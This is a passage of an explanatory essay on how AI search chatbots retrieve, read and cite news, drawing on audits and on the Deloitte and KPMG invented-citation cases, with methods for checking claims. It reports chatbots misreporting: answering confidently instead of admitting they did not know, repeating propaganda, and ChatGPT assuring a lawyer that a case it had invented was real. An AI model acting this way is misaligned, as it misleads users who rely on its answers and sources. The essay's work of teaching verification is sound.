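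A typical system first turns the user's question into a search query. If the user asks only how many people are crossing, the query names no period and may return articles from any year. ChatEurope (2026), a European media project whose chatbot answers only from its partners' articles, reports that questions naming a topic, a place and a period get the best answers. With vaguer questions, the articles are more likely to come from a period the user didn't mean. A query can also carry over a false assumption from the question. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) includes the question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a monastery that Russia had shelled. Readers can catch a bad query by checking the linked pages' subjects and dates against what they meant to ask.

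The system then ranks pages. One common method converts the query and each page into vectors, q and d, and scores the page by the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Search engines score a page partly by how similar it is to the query in subject and wording. On similarity alone, an article about small boats in 2025 can score as well as one about 2026, and a false article as well as a true one, so search engines usually add other signals, such as the date and the site's reputation. These don't always help. In tests for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. Readers can spot this kind of error by checking the date on the linked page.

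Next, the system selects passages, since whole pages are often too long to use. One passage might contain a running total of arrivals, and another the date the total runs to. If the model receives only the first, its input doesn't show what period the figure covers. A reader would have to open the page and read the text around the number to notice the missing date.

The model now receives the question and the passages as one long prompt and writes the answer by predicting tokens as usual. The passages usually make the figures they contain much more likely, but nothing requires the answer to agree with them. Gemini seems to have made its error at this stage. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total reported up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August. A reader who searched the linked pages for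 "12,210" would probably not have found it, and that is a good reason to doubt a statistic.

Finally, the system attaches citations. The model may write a numbered marker after a sentence, which ordinary software turns into a link to the page with that number. If the model writes the web address itself, it can produce one that doesn't exist. A working link can also lead to the wrong page. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT in May 2025 who the Pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April, and linked part of its answer to the Wikipedia article about Yle. To notice a wrong link like this, the reader has to open it and look for the claim.

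### Finding an article that Google can find

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well AI search tools find and identify news articles. As Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported that March, the researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave eight tools an excerpt from every article, for 1,600 queries in all. The tools had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

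The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37%, and Grok 3 got 94% wrong.

Some publishers ask AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) to stay away, so a tool may have failed to find an article because it had no access to it. The tool could still report that it found nothing, but ChatGPT never declined to answer in 200 attempts. It identified 134 articles incorrectly and signalled a lack of confidence only 15 times. This is the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe, here occurring when a system with search writes its answer. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more correct answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, because they gave definite answers more often.

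Crawler access doesn't explain all the failures either. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, yet Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. No publisher in the test blocked Copilot's crawler, but Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

The tools also miscited articles they had found. Some linked to copies on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original. A copy may support a claim just as well, but its reader could miss a correction the publisher made later. Over its 200 queries, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages.

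These results don't give an error rate for news answers in general. Few people ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt, and a tool might get a story right while crediting the wrong outlet. The researchers also ran each query only once, on tools that are now well over a year old.

### Reading the page and crediting it

The EBU and BBC study used questions that audiences had asked, such as "What does NATO do?" In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 such questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and added opinion.

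The study found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common cause of significant problems, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
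| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raises the averages considerably. Without it, they fall to about 34% for any significant problem and 18% for sourcing. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to Radio France" with a link to some other site or no link. The EBU suggests that its prompts may have caused this, because each began with an instruction such as "Use Radio France sources where possible". Most people don't include such instructions, so Gemini's sourcing may have been better in ordinary use. The four assistants were about equally accurate, with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

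The published examples show errors at several of the five steps.

| Question | What the assistant did | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Why do people hate Tesla? | Perplexity reported that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had nothing on this, although it had articles | Retrieval |
| What does NATO do? | Copilot relied on an article from 2014 and a video from 2022 | Retrieval |
| How did Trump calculate the tariffs? | Gemini described tariffs on "fentanyl-related items". In the cited page, they were a punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking | Reading |
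| Did Elon Musk do a Nazi salute? | Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he did not | Reading |
| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | Perplexity attributed a description of Orbán's rule to a German news programme, but the cited page didn't contain it | Citation |
| How did the Los Angeles fires start? | Gemini credited its explanation to CBC News, but none of its five links went to CBC | Citation |

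Reading failures are the hardest for a user to notice. The link works and leads to a page on the right subject from a respected outlet, so the user has to compare the sentence with the passage to find the error.

Some errors result from combining several pages, each of which was accurate when it appeared. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Death tolls rise for weeks after an earthquake, so an answer that mixes an article from the second day with one from the second week will be wrong even if both reported the toll accurately.

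The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, even though the earlier round had used paid versions of three of the four assistants. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but this drop could be due to chance because the two rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers.

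The raters worked for broadcasters with an interest in how AI companies use their content, which may have made them strict about what counted as significant, but most of the examples are plain errors. The figures are also getting old. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% in July 2026, although that figure described products from more than a year earlier.

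### Measuring whether a citation supports its claim

The EBU's sourcing rating applied to whole answers, so its 31% includes answers with no sources as well as answers whose sources didn't contain the claim. The figure is sometimes misread as the share of citations that don't support their claims.

It would be more informative to report separately the share of citations that support their claims and the share of claims that have a supporting citation. If an answer makes five factual claims, links four of them, and three of the linked pages support their claims, the first measure is 75% and the second is 60%. An answer with ten claims and a single good link would score 100% on the first and 10% on the second. Long lists of links make an answer harder to check. Perplexity gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK 19 links in its answer about the Myanmar earthquake and referred to only three of them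 in the text. Yle's reviewers used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that only give an impression of research.

Direct quotations are easier to check, because the quoted words either appear in the source or don't. Among 1,053 answers containing quotations, the EBU found significant errors in 12%. In one, Perplexity quoted the leader of a British trade union as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". She had said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", which is close in meaning but worded differently. A short program that searched the cited page for the exact words would catch such cases.

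A later study found that chatbots that cite better sources don't always give more accurate answers. The startup Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 30% of the answers. Claude cited the best sources on average, but 41% of its answers contained an error. ChatGPT had errors in about 9% of its answers, but it cited state-owned media in 51% of its answers on foreign policy, more than any other chatbot.

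Forum AI used its own AI model as the grader, so some of these differences may reflect the grader's mistakes. A chatbot that writes longer answers can also look much less accurate without being wrong more often per claim. If each claim independently has a 3.5% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has about a 30% chance (1 − 0.965¹⁰) of containing at least one error, while an answer with three claims has about a 10% chance.

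A citation protects a reader only if somebody opens the cited source. In a 2026 survey of 27 markets, described in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines.

### When the page contradicts the weights

A fetched page is most useful when it adds to or contradicts the model's training text, but the model may still answer from what it learned in training. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot who the Pope was in May 2025, it named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death, citing the same Wikipedia article for both. The date very probably came from the article, whereas "the current pope is Francis" had been true in twelve years of earlier text. In an answer to Radio France that month, Gemini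 presented Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information.

Both cases look like parametric knowledge overriding the page, but they could also be careless reading. To test this, researchers would have to give a model the same question with a passage that names Francis, with one that names Leo, and with no passage. If the answer was the same each time, the page wasn't affecting it. If the answer changed with the passage but was sometimes wrong, the cause would be careless reading. Adarsh and colleagues found some internal evidence of a conflict between training and page. Passages that contradicted a model's training changed the direction of the truth vectors more than passages that agreed with it.

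Following the page every time wouldn't be a good rule, because the page may be the one that is wrong. Suppose a minister's post changes hands in one year out of ten, the model's training text is a year old, and a page names a new minister. Assume that the site always reports a real change, and that when there has been no change, it wrongly reports one 1% of the time. The probability that there really is a new minister is then

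0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92%

If the site invents a change 30% of the time, the probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), about 27%. The model should follow the first page and doubt the second, but it can do this only if it can tell the sites apart. Yle's reviewers complained that the assistants treated all sources as equally reliable.

### After somebody publishes a correction

Reynolds's idea of live answerability is that a new discrepancy can still affect the output. This suggests another test, which is to ask a chatbot the same question before and after someone publishes a correction. Full Fact (2026) did roughly this in an analysis published in August. Its journalists asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after writing about them. The table shows which models got four of these items wrong, according to the charity's lists of mistakes.

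| Item | Wrong before the article | Still wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video of a September 2025 march, presented as one from May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
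| AI-generated video of a cost of living protest | Grok | Grok |

On these items, the number of listed errors fell from 12 to 5. The articles shouldn't get credit for the whole improvement, because chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next. A model that was wrong the first time would sometimes be right the second time even if nobody had published anything. Other outlets may also have covered the same fakes between the two attempts. A better test would include similar false claims that nobody had publicly checked yet, and would ask about each claim many times.

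The remaining errors may have occurred because the system did not search, searched without finding the article, or retrieved the article but the model did not use it. Pictures add another difficulty, since a written fact check is useful only if the system matches the user's image to the one in the article. Some errors also involved treating real material as fake. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to describe real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

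Full Fact's ten-week test also found answers that lagged behind the facts. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Several chatbots gave that date on some days but answered 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. In Nozick's terms, these answers fail the if-true condition. The answers about the trophy changed from day to day, although the fact stayed the same and plenty of pages reported it.

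### Pages that repeat a falsehood

Search also exposes a model to pages written to mislead it. In August 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a Russian influence operation, and six of the ten repeated it as fact, as The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports. Any site carrying the story would have fully supported an answer that cited it.

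Over the whole audit, the chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of cases, about twice the rate of a year earlier. In the same period, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard links both changes to the addition of live web search. A chatbot with search nearly always has some page to write from, so it has less reason to decline, and the only pages about a new falsehood may be the ones spreading it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the underlying models also changed during the year. The scores for individual chatbots are also rough. They are all consistent with 30 answers per chatbot, and with that few, one answer changes a score by more than three percentage points.

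Later results look somewhat better, but the audits used different claims, so the figures don't form a reliable trend. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 tools on ten false claims in January, and the tools repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In August, NPR and NewsGuard reported on 30 questions based on false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, and every chatbot rejected the premise of the question about the monastery.

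NPR also put its questions to ordinary search engines and compared how often each kind of tool left a false narrative unchallenged. Chatbots did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. The comparison is useful because a person who doesn't ask a chatbot will often type the same question into a search engine and find many of the same pages. At least on this kind of question, a model that reads the pages before answering can do better than a list of them.

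### What search adds

The number of small-boat arrivals in the first half of 2026 is a good example of what retrieval can do. A model trained before July 2026 can't have that total in its weights, so without looking it up, it could only guess. Most of the chatbots got it right, so the total must have come from outside the models. If the official count had been different, their answers would presumably have been different too.

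The benefit of search is harder to measure on questions that a model might answer from memory. The cleanest method is to give the same model the same questions with and without outside material. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes such an experiment, in which models labeled claims by how true they were. Using only their built-in knowledge, they scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to each label and has a maximum of 1. Reasoning raised scores by only 0.06, and web search was also not enough for reliable fact-checking. The researchers found that high-quality, preselected evidence was the key to better results.

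This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that most of the models stopped making errors on questions about scientists once the prompt contained both profiles. In both studies, people had searched for and chosen the material. A live search system has to do both itself, and the Tow Center's results suggest how often those steps can fail.

News organisations can limit a chatbot to articles they have checked, as ChatEurope does. Its team reports that this works as long as the collection contains the answer, which requires a large and constantly updated set of articles. It also found that many users wanted advice about their own situation, which news articles can't supply. A checked collection keeps out most false pages, but the model still has to read the articles correctly. ChatEurope first used the fastest model available, whose answers left out details from the articles, then switched to a slower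 one that left out fewer.

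## Invented references in consultancy reports and how claims are checked

A language model can write a reference as it writes any other text, by predicting a plausible author, title, publisher and page range, so the source may not exist. Two of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms have published reports with such references, Deloitte in July 2025 and KPMG in October 2025.

### Deloitte and a book nobody wrote

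In December 2024, an Australian government department commissioned Deloitte to review the system it uses to enforce the obligations of people on welfare. The 237-page report cost 440,000 Australian dollars (Newsday, 2025). Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a book he had never heard of by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He knew at once that the book was either a hallucination or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

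The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, later released its correspondence about the report. Crawford had confirmed that the book, supposedly a study of Australia's welfare agency, did not exist. A second book that the report listed under her name did not exist either. She had written a real book on the rule of law for the same publisher, and blog posts with titles like the invented ones, so the combination of author, subject and publisher was plausible. A book's exact title and page numbers, like a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from other facts, so a model that hasn't learned them can only fill in something of the right form.

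The report also attributed an invented two-sentence quotation about the burden of proof in welfare debts to "Justice Davis", citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a 2019 court order. According to a journalist's query in a second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the judge's name was Davies, her order had no such paragraphs, and the case number belonged to an unrelated migration case. The false quotation is worse than a garbled title because a reader could have relied on it as law.

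Deloitte's account changed as more errors came out. On 22 August, it assured the client department that the errors were limited to footnotes and the reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about the judge's words, and Deloitte eventually corrected its summary of the case in the body of the report. In early September, it told Australia's finance department that staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The client department had agreed to AI being used only to analyse computer code. It complained that nobody had told it AI was the cause, and asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. Deloitte agreed, and the client department published a corrected report on 3 October.

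Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true of findings based on interviews and internal documents, which the report also cited, but its first list of corrections gives some reason to doubt it for the rest. A source found afterwards can support a claim, but the writer can't have got the claim from it. Six footnotes had cited the invented Crawford book, each with its own page range, and Deloitte replaced them with a single real book chapter and no page numbers. It also replaced an invented article on regulating behaviour in social security with a real one on the structure of the Information Commissioner's office. NDTV quotes Rudge's complaint that the published revision substituted five or more new references for one invented reference.

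### KPMG and the AI agents

The KPMG report, *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, described how companies around the world were using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. GPTZero's investigators concluded in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that only five of the KPMG report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had altered titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to match to anything. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

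GPTZero also counts a garbled reference to a real page as a "hallucination", although this is a much smaller fault than citing a book that doesn't exist. A hurried person could also shorten a title, although GPTZero argues that nobody would paraphrase titles so consistently.

The investigators then judged whether the sources they could identify supported the report's claims. Their two lists together show that the quality of a reference revealed little about whether its source supported the claim.

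| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists as cited (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and the investigators didn't try to verify every claim. Still, somebody who checked only that the sources existed would have accepted the citation for UBS, a Swiss bank, because the article was real, even though it did not describe AI agents. In the source for a Dutch telecoms company, the "agents" were human staff. The source for a Japanese railway's AI agents was a 2019 press release that did not mention AI.

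The organisations themselves provided better evidence, because they are in a good position to know what software they use and they don't sell citation checkers. The International Accounting Bulletin reports that UBS told the Financial Times the claims about it were "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways called the passage about its agents "not accurate", and London's transport authority called the passage about its own agents "misleading".

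KPMG took the report down in 2026. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*, KPMG neither confirmed nor denied that AI had written the case studies. It said it was reviewing how the report came to be published and that it expects staff to validate content and verify sources. A third Big Four firm, EY, had withdrawn a report over similar allegations a month earlier.

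By then, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had covered KPMG's findings, and GPTZero found chatbots citing the report. If a chatbot had repeated the claim about UBS and linked to KPMG, its source would have fully supported the claim, even though UBS says it is false.

### Health answers and court filings

An audit of chatbots' health advice, published in BMJ Open in April 2026, also found invented references. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, according to HealthDay (2026). CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* says they also requested scientific references. ScienceAlert reports that no chatbot reliably produced a fully accurate list. The researchers found the citations "frequently incomplete or fabricated", as quoted in LBC's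 *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says*.

The audit's best-known figure, that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, concerns the advice, not the references. It also describes chatbots from February 2025, long before the current models. According to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*, the researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misleading advice, for example by asking which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for cancer. The results therefore don't show how often an ordinary health question gets a bad answer. Differences between chatbots are also less certain than they look, since Grok's 58% and ChatGPT's 52% are three answers apart.

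The measured rate of invented references also depends on what counts as invented. Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, proposed scoring each reference on six bibliographic details and on its relevance to the question. Such a score can distinguish a real article cited with the wrong year from one that doesn't exist.

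Lawyers have had the same trouble since at least 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with invented material. It passed 500 cases in late 2025 and has continued to grow. The database can't include inventions nobody noticed, so the true number must be higher. But court filings probably get more checking than most documents. The other side has a strong motive to look up every case and can usually do so in minutes, while a consultancy report has no opposing side to check it.

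### Checking one paragraph

Suppose a manager at a bank is deciding whether to buy AI agents, and an assistant hands her this paragraph, which a chatbot wrote:

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, uses AI agents for investment advice and compliance monitoring, according to FinTech Magazine's 2025 article "How UBS Deploys Microsoft AI Platform in Global Operations". UBS developed the agents' platform with Microsoft. In a 2025 report, KPMG found that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority.

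She should start by splitting the text into claims that can each be true or false on their own. The first sentence contains at least three: that UBS is Switzerland's largest bank, that it uses agents for investment advice, and that it uses them for compliance monitoring. If she checked the sentence as a whole, the true part about the bank's size could make the rest seem more reliable.

She then ranks the claims by how much harm an error would do. A mistake about the agents could be expensive if she buys the software because a competitor supposedly relies on it, while a mistake about UBS's rank among Swiss banks would be embarrassing at most. She ranks the claims before searching because she may run out of time, and the easiest claims to check are often the least important.

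Next, she confirms that each source exists by searching for the exact title and comparing the author, publisher and date. The FinTech Magazine article exists. KPMG's report did too, but KPMG has removed it, so she would need an archived copy. Failing to find a recent book from a known publisher is strong evidence that it was invented, but a missing web page may have been moved or deleted.

The fourth step is to read the source and see whether it supports the claim. GPTZero found that the article doesn't describe agents, so the paragraph's main claim is unsupported. The title suggests that UBS uses a Microsoft platform, but not that UBS helped develop it. The 55% figure does appear in KPMG's report.

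A source that supports the claim may still be unreliable, so she also considers who produced it, how they could know, and whether they gain from the claim. KPMG attributed the 55% only to "KPMG research". Another KPMG publication from the same month put the share of chief executives who call AI "a top investment priority" at 71%. The two surveys may have asked different questions, since "a top priority" is weaker than "their top priority", but KPMG's report doesn't include enough detail for her to find out. KPMG also withdrew the whole report, which is another reason for caution.

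She looks for a second, independent source for the claims that matter most. News articles about KPMG's report don't count, because they would all repeat the same mistake. UBS's reply to the Financial Times is independent of the report, and it contradicts the claim.

Finally, she records what she found and what remains unchecked, so that the next reader doesn't assume she verified everything.

| Claim | Cost of an error | Result |
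|---|---|---|
| UBS uses agents for investment advice | High | Source exists but doesn't support it, and UBS denies it |
| UBS uses agents for compliance monitoring | High | Same |
| UBS developed the platform with Microsoft | Medium | UBS disputes the passage that made this claim in KPMG's report |
| 55% of chief executives rank AI top | Medium | In KPMG's withdrawn report, with no independent confirmation |
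| UBS is Switzerland's largest bank | Low | Not checked |

Little of the paragraph is left. She could keep a sentence saying that KPMG reported a figure of 55% in a report it later withdrew, but that sentence would hardly help her decide.

### Asking the same model again

This procedure is slow, but several automated methods can do parts of it. The easiest is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, as Kalai and colleagues did.

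Comparing the exact words would give too many false alarms, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford published a method in Nature that compares meanings instead. A program groups the answers, treating two as equivalent if each implies the other, and then calculates the semantic entropy:

H = − Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

Here p(m) is the probability of meaning m, which one can estimate from the share of answers with that meaning. DeepSeek's three dates for Kalai's birthday have three different meanings, so H is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" all have the same meaning, so H is 0 even though the wording differs.

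Low entropy shows that the model's probability is concentrated on one meaning, which may be wrong. Suppose a model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it 95% of the time. The probability that five answers all repeat the mistake is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and in that case the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, such as random guesses, and it can't be expected to catch errors the model learned in training.

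Semantic entropy might do better on invented references, because a model that makes up a title will often make up a different one next time. But each attempt has to start fresh, because both people and models tend to copy a title that is already in a draft. Deloitte's report cited the invented study of the welfare agency under exactly the same title in footnote after footnote, and a reader could have taken the repetition as a sign of care.

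Asking the model to confirm its own answer is an even weaker check. One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real, and it answered that it was.

### Programs that search and models that judge

A second kind of aid consults outside material. FActScore, introduced in 2023, splits a generated biography into short factual statements and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, a 2024 method from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, uses web search instead of a fixed collection. A language model splits the answer into facts and rewrites each one to make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name. It then writes search queries, reads the results and decides whether they support the fact. GPTZero's citation checker searches the web and academic databases for each cited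 paper, according to Fortune (2026).

These programs automate the first, third and fourth steps of the manager's procedure fairly directly, but help less with the others. If the score is simply the share of facts that are supported, a wrong birthplace counts as much as a wrong drug dose, so an answer can raise its score by adding easy, harmless facts.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide an error in how the facts fit together. The sentence "Deloitte refunded part of its fee because a court found that its report misquoted a judge" is false because no court was involved. A program might extract only the claims that Deloitte refunded part of its fee and that its report misquoted a judge, and find support for both. To catch the error, it must also check the claim that a court's finding led to the refund.

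Searching the web can also fail to catch an error, because the web may contain the same error. Before the Financial Times contacted UBS, a program searching for evidence of the bank's AI agents could have found KPMG's report and articles based on it, and counted them as separate sources that agreed. To avoid this, the program would have to trace the articles back to the report, which few readers do.

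The last aid is a second language model that judges the claim. If it is given only the claim, it has to rely on its own training, which may contain the same mistakes. Ashuach and colleagues found that models tend to fail on the same questions, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated witnesses. A judge that is also given the source has an easier task, because it only needs to compare two texts. The checker that had both scientists' profiles in Hu and colleagues' tests had this kind of task.

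Even then, the judge measures whether a source supports a claim, which requires close reading. A model might match "agents" in KPMG's claim to "agents" in the Dutch telecoms company's story and miss that the agents in the story were people. Researchers can measure how often a judge makes such mistakes by testing it on claims that people have already checked, and counting separately the false claims it passes and the true ones it flags. Mathematics is the main exception to this need for reading, since a program can check a formal proof line by line.

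### What a good checker lets through

Suppose a document contains 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A checker catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True claims | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The checker has cut the share of false claims from 10% to about 1.2% (10 of 865). Readers may now trust the remaining ten more because they have passed a check. A checker also tends to miss the more plausible errors, such as a claim that slightly misstates a real source.

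Somebody also has to review the 135 flagged claims, a third of which are true. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same checker would catch nine and wrongly flag about 50 true ones. Roughly 85% of its warnings would be false alarms, and a busy editor might stop reading them.

A citation checker can miss flawed citations or flag sound ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't describe both errors. Fortune reports GPTZero's claim that its tool is more than 99% accurate. GPTZero explains in its KPMG investigation that the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but has a higher false positive rate because it flags any citation it can't verify online. A buyer would also need to know the false positive rate, which will depend on the material, since older books and government factsheets are harder to find online than recent computer science papers.

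If a second checker had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, running it on the 865 passed claims would catch nine of the ten remaining false claims and wrongly flag about 43 more true ones. If both checkers used the same model or the same search results, the second might miss all ten. It would be better to have a person read the sources for the claims where an error would do the most harm, whatever the checker reports.

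### Whether people check

The Deloitte correspondence shows that on 1 July 2025, three days before Deloitte delivered the final report, an official in the department sent the firm a list of twelve problems with the draft's footnotes and references. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers, so somebody had evidently clicked on the links. The invented books and articles had no links, so this kind of check could not have caught them.

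After Rudge's complaint, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations checked the references one by one. Its staff could not find about a dozen of the works cited in the final report, though some of these may exist. They also found that the name of the speaker in one footnote, "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", seemed to combine the names of two people, a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes.

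Even this careful check was inconsistent. The report repeatedly gave the number of an Ombudsman's report as 3 instead of 2. The staff noted the mistake in three footnotes but marked two others with the same mistake as accurate. They also approved references to an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney without noting that Deloitte's shorter statement and the main report gave different law journals for it. These slips are minor, but the staff made them while looking for errors after a public embarrassment.

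Specialist reviewers miss invented references too. In January 2026, GPTZero reported finding them in papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Reviewers mainly judge whether the research is sound, and few would look up a reference that seems ordinary. Few people who get news from chatbots open the sources regularly, either.

These cases don't show how often professionals fail to check references. An invented reference that an editor catches before publication never makes the news, so nearly all the public cases are failures. They suggest that people check what is quick to check, such as whether a link works, and assume that an earlier reader checked the rest. Rudge found the invented book because he happened to know its supposed author. Looking up a reference takes a few minutes, so at five minutes each, one person could have checked the report's 141 footnotes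 in about 12 hours.

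## Mathematical proofs checked by a program

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems in an evaluation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts form 372 families, and a family can include several consequences or alternative proofs of one result. The model therefore didn't necessarily solve 722 problems, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

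Many of the results also have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By late November, about 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

### What Lean checks

The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* uses the example that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Trying a few pairs suggests the pattern, but only a proof covers every pair. In Lean, the statement and a proof could look like this:

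```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Int)
    (hm : ∃ a : Int, m = 2 * a)
    (hn : ∃ b : Int, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : Int, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Int.mul_add]⟩
```

The first four lines, up to ":= by", are the statement. Here m and n are whole numbers, and ∃ means "there exists". The assumptions are that m is twice some whole number a and n is twice some whole number b. The conclusion is that m + n is twice some whole number c.

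The last three lines are the proof. It takes a and b from the assumptions and sets c = a + b. It then replaces m and n with 2a and 2b, and uses the fact, already proved in Lean's library, that 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b.

Lean expands these lines into a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions, or results it has already accepted. If the proof had used c = a − b, 2a + 2b would have had to equal 2(a − b), which is false in general, so Lean would have rejected the proof.

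This works because of the Curry–Howard correspondence, a link between logic and computing that treats a statement as a type of data and a proof as a program that produces data of that type. The proof above is a program that takes two numbers, m and n, with evidence that each is even, and returns a number c with evidence that m + n = 2c. The kernel checks that the program returns what the statement requires.

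Long proofs can be much harder for human referees to check. According to The Indian Express, referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and still couldn't certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

### Why it no longer matters how the model found the proof

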